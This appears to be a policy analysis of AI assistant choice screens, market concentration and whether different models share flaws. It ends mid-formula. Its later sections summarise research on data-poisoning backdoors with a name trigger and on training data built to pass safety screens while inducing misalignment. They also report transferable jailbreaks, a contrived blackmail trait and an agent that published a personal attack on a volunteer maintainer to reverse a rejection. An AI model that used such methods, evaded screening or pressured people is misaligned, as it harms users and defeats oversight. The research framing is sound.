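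Google's *Choice Screen Options* lists the top five options on Android, in alphabetical order, as Bing, DuckDuckGo, Google Search, Perplexity and Yahoo! JAPAN. ChatGPT is not among them, even though it had 55.6 percent of visits to the main assistants' websites in Japan in September. Apple's choice screen for Safari has Ecosia instead of Perplexity, according to All Things How's *iOS 26.2 adds Safari search choice in Japan ahead of new rules*.

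Google's list covers December 2026 to November 2027 and has only just come into force, so it is too early to tell how Perplexity performs. Japan's regulator has published reports from Google and Apple on the law's first few months, up to 31 March 2026. The summary in MLex's *Japan publishes second Apple, Google smartphone-law compliance reports* (2026) includes no figures on which providers people selected.

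In September, Perplexity had 0.4 percent of visits to AI assistant websites in Japan and 0.5 percent in South Korea. If its share rose over the next year in Japan but not in South Korea, that would be some evidence that a choice screen can help a small AI company. Yahoo Japan might gain more, because it is already widely used there, as Yandex was in Russia. The Japanese rules, as Google describes them, still allow it to pay phone makers to pre-install its products.

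### A shift of 1 point or 15 points

The table shows how the concentration index would change if 1 or 15 percent of all assistant use moved from one product to another. It starts from the worldwide website shares for October 2026 and treats each assistant as having its own model. This is not always true. Apple, for example, has a deal to use Google's model for Siri.

| Where use moves | Index after a 1-point shift | Index after a 15-point shift |
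|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| From Gemini to ChatGPT | 0.403 | 0.537 |
| From Gemini to Claude | 0.394 | 0.403 |
| From ChatGPT to Claude | 0.388 | 0.307 |

A reasonable guess is that a simple choice screen would shift shares by about one percentage point, because similar screens in Europe have moved search and browser shares by about two points or less. The effect could be larger for assistants, since more people know the main alternatives and have tried them. It could be smaller, because people who prefer ChatGPT can already open it directly. Either way, the shift would barely change concentration, and would raise it slightly if most switchers chose ChatGPT. It would also be hard to detect, because shares can move more than that in a single month, as when Claude gained 1.9 points in October 2026.

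A 15-point shift would need something much stronger, such as the two-week Bing trial that Allcott and colleagues simulated. A trial might also improve people's opinions of a less familiar assistant. In Zou's survey, 41 percent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Some of that gap must be due to people who trust Claude being more likely to use it. People could also avoid a trial on the home button more easily than one in a search bar, because they could keep opening the ChatGPT app.

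A strong rival could also produce a shift of this size. Gemini's share of website visits rose from 5.6 percent in February 2025 to 23.3 percent in January 2026 without a choice screen, helped by Google's distribution. That reduced concentration because most of the gain came from ChatGPT. But a 15-point shift from Gemini to ChatGPT would raise the index from 0.397 to 0.537, so a regulator trying to reduce concentration would need to know which assistants people were likely to choose before making a screen more powerful. The regulator could offer the trial only to smaller assistants, but it would then be choosing which companies to help.

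## Whether different brands run different models

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each run on their own developers' models, so switching between them changes which model a person uses. Smaller brands, which a choice screen is supposed to help, often run on other companies' models. Perplexity and DuckDuckGo's duck.ai, for example, use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A choice screen could therefore spread people across more brands while leaving most of them on the same few models.

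### The layers beneath an assistant

An AI assistant has a brand, an app, standing instructions and safety filters, all built around an underlying model. Developers train the model on a large body of data, which sometimes includes text written by other models. The model runs in a data centre, usually on a cloud company's computers, and many assistants also look things up in a search index.

The consequences of a flaw depend on which of these layers it is in. A badly written instruction affects one brand, while a flaw in a model can affect every brand that uses it. An error in widely used training data can affect models from different developers. A cloud failure can take several assistants offline, but it doesn't make them give bad advice, and people notice it at once.

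Rival AI companies share more models and computing infrastructure than their brands suggest. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, and OpenAI has computing agreements with the same three companies.

According to the French regulator, a company can build a model, pay to use another company's through an API (a connection between two companies' software), or download one with open weights, meaning that its developer has published the trained model. Using an API creates the strongest dependence because the supplier runs the model and can change or withdraw it. Open weights give a company more independence but require more technical skill. Because the supplier can't update downloaded copies, it can't push a bad update or a fix onto everyone.

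### Who supplies whom

Most of this table comes from the Autorité's July 2026 opinion. The duck.ai entry comes from The Next Web's *DuckDuckGo installs jumped 18% after Google killed the blue links* (2026).

| Assistant | Company | Underlying models |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Its own |
| Gemini | Google | Its own |
| Claude | Anthropic | Its own |
| Vibe, formerly Le Chat | Mistral | Its own |
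| Siri | Apple | Apple's, with the next generation based on Gemini |
| Copilot | Microsoft | OpenAI's and others, plus Microsoft's own |
| Alexa+ | Amazon | Amazon's Nova and other companies' |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | Other companies', including OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| duck.ai | DuckDuckGo | Anthropic's, Meta's, Mistral's and OpenAI's |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the world market in May, so for most current use the brand is still a good guide to the model. Siri is the most important exception because it comes with every iPhone.

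In a joint statement in January, Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). These models will help support Apple's AI features, including a more personalised Siri, but the features will still run on Apple's devices and private cloud. Siri and Gemini will therefore share a family of models, though not necessarily the same version. Siri might well be unaffected by a bad update to the Gemini app, but a flaw already in the models Apple received would be more likely to affect it, unless Apple's own training removed the flaw.

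Many Android phones already come with Gemini. Once Siri uses Gemini-based models too, most people who keep their phone's built-in assistant will depend on Google's models, whether they own an iPhone or an Android phone. Google Search adds to this dependence. Rijo identifies the new model behind its conversational mode as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which in July was also the latest model behind the Gemini assistant.

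Gemini's share of website visits leaves out Siri and Google's AI answers in search. Counting them would raise the share of use that depends on Google's models. The increase might be large enough that a choice screen for the home button would reduce concentration by moving people from Gemini to ChatGPT, rather than increase it as predicted, but the website figures aren't enough to tell.

Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, added Anthropic's to the business version in 2025, and is also developing its own, called MAI. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Copilot may or may not get a different model, and can't tell from the name.

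Perplexity and duck.ai use models from several suppliers, so they can move users to another model if one goes wrong. On duck.ai, people can also pick the model themselves. Apple planned to let people choose rival models for Siri queries in iOS 27, according to The Next Web. A choice between models inside one product may be more useful against monoculture than a choice between brands.

### Training on a rival's outputs

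A company that builds its own model can still inherit a rival's flaws through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate a large number of answers written by another. In 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca this way for less than $600, by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model.

The new model learns the old one's mistakes along with its skills. If the old model often recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the new one learns to recommend that dose too. The developer can filter out only the errors it knows about.

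Some traits can also pass between models through text that appears harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Traits generally didn't pass between models with different starting points, so a company that built its model from scratch and trained it on a rival's answers probably wouldn't inherit the rival's hidden traits. Its model could still pick up any flaw that appears in the answers themselves.

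Outsiders may struggle to find out when a company has used another developer's outputs to build a competing model. The leading developers' terms forbid customers to do this, so a company that did has a good reason not to disclose it.

### What happened with search engines and browsers

Several of the search engines on past choice screens used results from Microsoft's Bing. DuckDuckGo still relies partly on Bing's index, though it also uses its own web crawler and does its own ranking. When Bing failed on 23 May 2024, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, Copilot and ChatGPT's web search failed too, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage*.

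Some other services took longer to recover than Bing. Around 10:30 am Eastern, nine hours after the trouble began, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia announced that they were coming back, according to Slashdot's *Thursday's Bing API Outage Took Down DuckDuckGo, Copilot, and ChatGPT Search*. At noon, Microsoft was still reporting only a partial recovery for Copilot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024).

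Google Search doesn't use Bing, so its users were unaffected. Someone who had switched from Google to DuckDuckGo was therefore exposed to different failures, and had slightly reduced the country's dependence on Google. But switching from Bing to DuckDuckGo had given people little protection, and anyone who kept Ecosia as a backup for DuckDuckGo had no backup that morning.

Browsers have a similar problem, because Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave all use Chromium, an open-source project that Google leads. A security flaw in Chromium's engine can affect all of them, and each company has to release its own update after Google fixes the shared code. Firefox has a separate engine. After the EU's browser choice screens appeared in 2024, an Android user who switched from Chrome to Firefox got a different engine, while one who switched to Opera kept the same one.

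On iPhones, even Firefox has generally used the same engine as Safari. Apple required every iPhone browser to use its WebKit engine until March 2024, when it began to allow other engines in the EU, and browser companies were slow to switch. So the large rise in Firefox use on iPhones probably did little to diversify browser engines.

### Counting brands and counting models

When H by brand falls, H by model can stay the same, as in the earlier example with four assistants, or even rise. Suppose six assistants, A to F, run on three models, X, Y and Z. The table uses invented shares to show three ways 10 percent of all users might move. A simple choice screen would probably move far fewer users, but a shift this large makes the differences easy to see.

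| Assistant | Model | Before | From A to B and C | From A to F | From D to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| B | X | 10% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| C | X | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| D | Y | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| E | Y | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| F | Z | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| **H by brand** | | **0.255** | **0.205** | **0.215** | **0.245** |
| **H by model** | | **0.435** | **0.435** | **0.365** | **0.495** |

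H by brand falls in all three cases. It falls most when A's users move to B and C, but those users all stay on model X, so H by model doesn't change. Only the move to F reduces H by model. When users move from D to B, a big brand loses customers to a small one, but the most popular model gains users.

A short formula explains the last result. If a proportion *x* of all users moves from a supplier with share *s* to one with share *r*, the index changes by:

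2*x*(*r* − *s* + *x*)

If 10 percentage points of share move from brand D, which has 25 percent, to brand B, which has 10 percent, H by brand changes by 2 × 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.25 + 0.10) = −0.01. The same move shifts 10 points from model Y, which has 35 percent, to model X, which has 55 percent, so H by model changes by 2 × 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.35 + 0.10) = +0.06.

A regulator can estimate H by brand from web traffic. To calculate H by model, it would need to know which models answered users' questions on Perplexity, Copilot and other assistants, and only the companies have those records. Even with those records, H by model counts a distilled copy as fully independent of the original model.

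### One place for each model

A regulator could base eligibility on models instead of brands. Each provider would declare which model its assistant uses, and the choice screen would show no more than one assistant per model.

The closest precedent is a rule from Google's original search choice screen that allowed only one search engine per parent company. The *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* supports keeping this rule to stop companies from creating several brands on the same engine.

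Without such a rule, the UK plan could reward companies for launching extra brands. With 25 eligible providers, a brand outside the top five has a 35 percent chance of appearing, the figure Rijo reports. If its owner launches four more brands and they all qualify, 24 brands compete for the seven random places. The chance that at least one of the owner's five brands appears is then 85 percent, while every other competing brand's chance falls to 29 percent.

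The one-per-company rule would stop this, but it would not stop separately owned brands from using the same engine. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia have different owners, so all three could appear on a screen even though one fault took them all down in 2024. A model developer could likewise license its model to four independent companies, with much the same result as launching four brands.

A strict limit of one assistant per model would prevent different brands from running the same model, but it would weaken competition. If ChatGPT took the only place for OpenAI's models, Perplexity might lose its place, even though the CMA named both as examples of the new services people use for search. Licensing also helps small companies enter the market. In *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google’s General Search Services*, Cooper and Arnao (2026) argue that the UK needs rules on syndication,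 in which a search company supplies its results to rivals. Such rules could produce more search brands, but if Google were the supplier, many of those brands would depend on Google's engine.

Google could reduce this conflict by drawing seven models at random and then one brand for each, instead of drawing seven brands. Small companies that license a model would still have a chance of appearing, but adding brands would no longer improve a model's chances. The CMA would have to require this, because its January draft, *User choice conduct requirement v2*, would allow Google to select providers only by the published criteria.

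Suppliers could get around a model-counting rule in several ways. A company could license a model, train it a little more and give it a new name. The regulator would then have to decide how much retraining makes a different model, as it would for Apple's Gemini-based models. A company could also declare one model but send most questions to another, or switch models the day after approval and go unchecked until the next six-monthly review.

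The CMA could close some of these gaps by requiring companies to report what share of UK questions each model answered and which earlier model each one came from. These reports would reveal renamed models and secret switching if companies reported honestly. They would not reliably reveal distillation, since a distilled model can have separate code, weights and ownership. To detect it, a regulator would have to give the assistants the same questions and check whether they make the same mistakes.

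## Whether different models share the same flaws

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which limits how much safety people gain by using different ones. On one large set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from shared flaws and how much from questions that are hard for any model. The failures that matter most for safety are rarer than test mistakes, and some of them, such as a bad update, clearly affect only one developer's models.

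### Measuring shared error

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. If two models miss the same 100 multiple-choice questions and pick the same wrong option on 60 of them, their agreement rate is 60 percent. With three wrong options per question, two models picking among them at random would agree about 33 percent of the time.

This measure doesn't account for how often the models are wrong together. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 40 questions (20 percent of 20 percent), not 100. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a measure that captures both how often the models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match. It is the share of questions with the same wrong answer from both models, out of all the questions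 that at least one model gets wrong. In the example, that is 60 out of 300, or 20 percent. With independent errors and wrong answers picked at random, it would be about 13 out of 360, or 4 percent.

A second assistant is a poor backup if it is often wrong on the same questions as the first. If it also gives the same wrong answers, the user may take them as confirmation.

Forecasts need a different measure, because a probability can be too high or too low, by a little or a lot. The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here is an invented example with two models and four events.

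| Event | Outcome | Model A's forecast | A's error | Model B's forecast | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The error correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two error columns. Both columns average zero, so ρ is the sum of the products of the paired errors, 0.74, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(0.74 × 0.84). This gives 0.94, so the two models are wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

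### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and models' ratings of a set of résumés.

| Dataset | Models | Items | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
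| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 résumé and job pairs | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would have by picking at random. For the résumés, where errors were measured against people's ratings, two models of average accuracy from different companies had an error correlation of about 0.65.

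Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the company mattered more, adding 6.6 points, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

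The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes weakens the case for choice screens, because the leading assistants all run on very accurate models. But accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them can fail together on fewer questions even as their remaining mistakes become more alike.

Part of the finding may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. When the key is wrong on a question, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. If 3 percent of the key is wrong, those questions make up less than a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60 percent, but nearly a third for a model that scores 90 percent.

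Comparing mistakes can also reveal that models sold under different brands are related. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A regulator who saw such a result would have good reason to ask both companies where their models came from.

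To test the effects of shared mistakes, the study also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants received no interviews when each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of that difference is reasonable, since any competent ranking puts weak applicants near the bottom, but applicants still get far fewer second chances than 20 separate firms seem to offer.

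In another test, the researchers used one model to grade the answers of others. It gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. People who use Gemini to check ChatGPT's answers have the same problem.

### Forecasts from three developers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The signed errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and that consulting all of them is barely better than consulting one.

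The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and the models made their forecasts in 2025, so some answers may have leaked into their training data. Spiro flagged 27.1 percent of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were correct and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, versus 0.77 for the full set, so these suspected leaks don't explain the correlation. The check would miss answers that were in the training data of only one or two of the models.

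A more serious problem is that signed errors are correlated even when the forecasts have nothing in common, because the same outcome enters both errors. Take two people who write down a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and suppose that half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 1/12. The correlation of their errors is therefore:

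(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

That is almost the same as Spiro's average, although the two people are guessing independently. The three models did better than random guessing, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly, but they weren't very good at forecasting. The Brier score, the usual measure for forecasts, is the average squared error, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. After Spiro removed the likely leaks, GPT-4o scored 0.242 and Gemini 0.248, though removing questions that every model got right makes them look worse than they were. Much of the correlation could simply be because none of the models could reliably predict what would happen.

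Spiro compares the result with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from an earlier study. A fairer comparison would use people who answered the same 568 questions.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared flaw. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Metaculus forecasters had made similar mistakes before ChatGPT existed. Their biases correlated with the models' at 0.87 across five topics, although with so few topics this could be due to chance. Every developer collects what people write about the future, and the models may have learned from it to expect too much change.

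### Uniform answers and shared biases

Most people ask assistants for advice or help with writing, where there is no single right answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 models. Participants chose between responses reflecting different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone dealing with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese.

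Changing the instructions increased variety more than changing the model did. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. Answers that one model produced this way were also better for teaching a model people's varied preferences than ordinary answers from 21 models. So the models can give other answers, but their developers have all settled on similar defaults.

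If most assistants give the same kind of advice by default, any harm in that advice reaches most users, whichever brand they choose. Uniform answers aren't necessarily bad, though, and a secular reply to a grieving person is hardly dangerous.

Models can also share biases on factual questions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on the features of writing systems. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5 to 81.5 percent, and all four wrongly attributed or denied the same features more often than the features' overall frequency would explain. This is stronger evidence of shared bias than a high failure rate on the same questions, because difficulty alone wouldn't push every model in the same direction. It also suggests that adding a Chinese model to a choice screen would not guarantee different mistakes.

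### How much depends on the definition of independence

Researchers can only say that models agree too much after deciding how much independent models would agree. Jo and colleagues show that most of the apparent monoculture can disappear depending on the baseline chosen. They reanalyse data from a study by Kim and colleagues, and Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.

Two models' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both always get 500 easy ones right, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each of the other 500 right. Each model then scores about 75 percent. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 questions, both would be wrong on about 63. They are actually both wrong on about 125, which gives an error correlation of 0.33.

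Jo and colleagues correct for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they use, the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is:

Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the item is, *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that turns the total into a probability. Any correlation left after fitting this equation counts as excess agreement. The models on both leaderboards looked strongly correlated when every item had the same difficulty in the equation, but the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative, when difficulty could vary.

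The correction can also remove correlation that comes from shared flaws. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so the method infers it from how many models get the question wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by fitting the equation to OpenAI's models alone. The models appeared almost independent, although they probably had a lot in common. Their correlation became visible only as the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right.

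They also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement. The estimate therefore depends on which models and questions a researcher includes, and on how much of the agreement the researcher attributes to the difficulty of the questions.

The Hugging Face data still show some monoculture after the correction. The models fall into two groups, by developer and model family. These groups don't match skill in particular subjects, which would be the most obvious explanation other than monoculture. The Helm data are inconclusive because they fit both models that differ only in overall ability and models so similar that the method can't detect what they share.

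If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all get a medical question wrong, switching between them won't help, whether the cause is a shared flaw or a hard question. The dispute over the cause therefore matters less to someone choosing an assistant than to researchers. The cause does affect the remedy, because a developer could fix a shared flaw with different training data but would need a better model to answer a hard question.

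It is also easier to tell which models are more alike than how alike models are in general. When researchers compare pairs of models on the same questions, every pair faces the same difficulty. Researchers have used this kind of comparison to find that models from the same company share more mistakes. Tieman and Markou also used it when they tested 38 models from 20 providers.

Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Answers with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. The researchers then removed similarity that came only from the answers' length and characters. On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22.

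The models differed enough for combining them to be useful. Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most varied sets of five models from about 500,000 sets and let each set vote. The varied sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other sets of equally accurate models. This reduction of about a tenth went to people who could consult five models at once. The researchers suspect that the effect is small because today's models vary so little.

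### How far different flaws would spread

Average error correlations are a poor guide to whether models share a particular flaw. The flaw's origin matters more, because it determines how many developers' models the flaw can affect. The table roughly sorts flaws by origin.

| Flaw | Likely reach | Would a more varied population contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad update | One developer's models | Yes |
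| Outage | One developer, and companies that rely on it | Yes |
| Trait inherited from a developer's older model | One developer, possibly for several generations | Mostly |
| Attack that transfers between models | Several developers, with varying success | Partly |
| Poisoned public data | Any developer that collects it | Partly |
| Common error in public text | Most developers | Very little |
| Weakness of a common training method | Most developers | Very little |

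#### Flaws that stop at one developer

The clearest example of a failure confined to one company's assistant is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which never reached people using Claude or Gemini. OpenAI traced the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. If more of ChatGPT's users had been using other assistants that week, fewer people would have received the flattery.

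However, people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so any developer that relies too heavily on ratings could make the same mistake. A more varied market would make each such accident smaller, and they would probably happen at different times, but it would not prevent them.

An outage also affects only one developer, unless other companies depend on its service, as DuckDuckGo and Ecosia did on Bing when it failed in 2024. Flaws in a model likewise spread to the companies that license it.

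Some flaws are confined to one company's models but persist from one version to the next. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied three traits that a partly trained version of Gemini showed and their comparison models did not: negative emotions, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the "teacher", an existing model whose answers they had used as training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not.

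A company that uses its older models to train its newer ones could therefore pass on a flaw for years without noticing. People who switched to a developer that used a different teacher model would escape that flaw. This is a good reason to want several independently built models. Distilling from a rival's model reduces the benefit of having several, because it can copy the rival's flaws.

#### Flaws in shared training data

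Models from different developers can share a flaw if they are trained on the same data. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between two causes of shared failure. Sometimes a model gets a question wrong because of chance events in its training, such as the random numbers it started from, and retraining it on the same data can fix the error. In other cases the data lack the information the model needs, so retraining doesn't help.

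Their example is a small group of people who qualify for a loan but are missing from the training data. Suppose the group makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample could wrongly reject the whole group. Reducing the chance to 1 percent would take a sample of about 4,600 people. Giving the original 1,000 records to more companies would not reduce the chance.

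Developers of AI assistants train their models on much of the same public text. If nearly everything online about a rare disease is wrong, models from several companies will probably repeat the same errors. Adding another assistant to the choice screen would help only if its developer had better sources, such as medical records or a licensed textbook.

Someone could also deliberately plant harmful material in public data. It might not affect every developer, because the same material can have different effects in different training sets. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed this by fine-tuning small models (training them further on a set of examples). In one experiment, the "poisoned" examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt for them included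 the name Michael.

A model trained only on those examples never answered in German. When the researchers added ordinary number lists with other names or none, it answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The clean data had turned harmless-looking examples into a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. This probably happened because the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German habit goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The clean lists have the same task without the habit, so the model can learn to link the habit to the name.

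This version probably wouldn't spread from one developer's model to another's, because it depends on both models having the same starting point. But a second version used old-fashioned bird names from a book published in 1838, and no model wrote the examples. After training on these examples and enough clean data, Alibaba's Qwen answered like someone from the nineteenth century 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and Google's Gemma did so 77 percent of the time. With only the poisoned examples, neither did so more than 10 percent of the time.

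The method also worked with a harmful trait, though less strongly. When the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on its tasks, adding clean data raised Qwen's rate of misaligned answers from 7 to 16 percent, but only when Qwen was given instructions like those in the poisoned examples.

These results partly support the safety case and partly weaken it. Two developers could collect the same poisoned web pages, but only one might end up with a backdoor in its model because the rest of their data differed. Variety would then protect the other developer's users. But a developer that tested the suspicious pages in isolation might find nothing wrong with them, and its competitors could easily make the same mistake.

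#### Flaws in common methods

Developers also rely on similar defences, such as screening training data for harmful content, and these can have similar gaps. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass such a screen and still make a small research model misaligned. The screen was similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against it and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

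The researchers designed the contest to favour the attacker, screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The data may also work on more than one company's models. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic reproduced the result on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and on a Qwen model. But the data would have to reach several developers to cause a correlated failure. Companies usually keep fine-tuning data private, so a bad dataset would normally reach only one of them, unless it was public or a supplier had sold it to several.

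The experiment builds on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that the effect appeared in several models and was especially strong in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-Coder-32B. A survey of experts before the discovery was published showed that the effect was highly unexpected. This kind of flaw is the hardest to contain by having a variety of models, because it seems to come from how current models learn in general, and a new developer would probably build its model in much the same way.

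Attacks on one company's finished model can also work on another's. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions used freely available models to develop jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. Some also worked on commercial assistants from several companies, but much less often on some assistants than on others. Variety would therefore protect some users, at least until the attacker tried another attack. Unlike accidental failures, attacks can be tested on every leading model beforehand, so attackers will tend to find the weaknesses that models share.

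If a choice screen moved people to independently built models, it would help most to contain accidents inside one company, such as bad updates, outages and inherited quirks. It would help somewhat against poisoned data and transferable attacks. It would help very little against errors in public text or weaknesses in the methods that every leading developer uses, because users can't escape those by switching.

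### Test questions are only a proxy

Correlation on test questions may be a poor proxy for correlation of rare, serious failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A test the size of Helm, with about 14,000 questions, would catch 0.14 such failures on average, even if its questions resembled real conversations. Even if two models always failed together, researchers would need about a million conversations to see ten shared failures.

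Rare failures could be more correlated than ordinary mistakes, because attackers look for inputs that work on many models and developers use similar safety training. They could also be less correlated, because many start with a single company's decision. The GPT-4o update probably did little to change which multiple-choice questions the model got wrong, so a measure like Kim and colleagues' would not have detected the flaw. OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't detect it either.

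Multiple-choice tests are an even weaker guide to how AI agents behave when they carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. A regulator could not tell from knowledge test scores whether agents built on other models would do the same.

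Giving models from several developers the same dangerous situations would test more directly whether they share flaws. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran such simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, after earlier experiments had found similar misbehaviour across the industry. These simulations are designed to find failures under controlled conditions, so they can show that several companies' models are capable of the same harmful act. Estimating how often those models would fail together in ordinary use would require incident records from each company that are detailed enough to match failures across companies.

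## How much diversity would lower the risk

Moving one or two percent of users to another AI assistant would barely change the risk of a mass failure. Moving 15 percent could reduce it a lot if the assistants fail independently, but much less if they share most of their flaws. The history of software provides some evidence about which case is more realistic.

### The variance formula

Suppose that each assistant fails with probability *p* on any given occasion. An occasion could be a day on which a developer might release a bad update, or a question that many people ask. Let *sᵢ* be assistant *i*'s share of users, and let *Xᵢ* be 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. The share of users whose assistant fails is then:

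*L* = Σ *sᵢXᵢ*

The average of *L* is *p* however the users are divided, because the shares add up to 1. Switching people between equally reliable assistants therefore changes how bunched the failures are, but not the average harm. With a million users and a *p* of 1 percent per day, a single shared assistant would fail for everyone on about one day in 100. If the users were divided equally among 100 assistants that fail independently, an average of 10,000 people would experience a failure each day. Either way, there would be about a million failures every 100 days.

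The variance of *L* measures the bunching. Each *Xᵢ* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and any two have a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is their error correlation. Adding these up, weighted by the shares, gives:

Var(*L*) = *p*(1 − *p*) [Σ *sᵢ*² + ρ Σ *sᵢsⱼ*]

The second sum covers every pair of different assistants, counted in both orders. The first sum is the concentration index, H. The two sums together equal the square of the total share, which is 1, so the second is 1 − H. The formula becomes:

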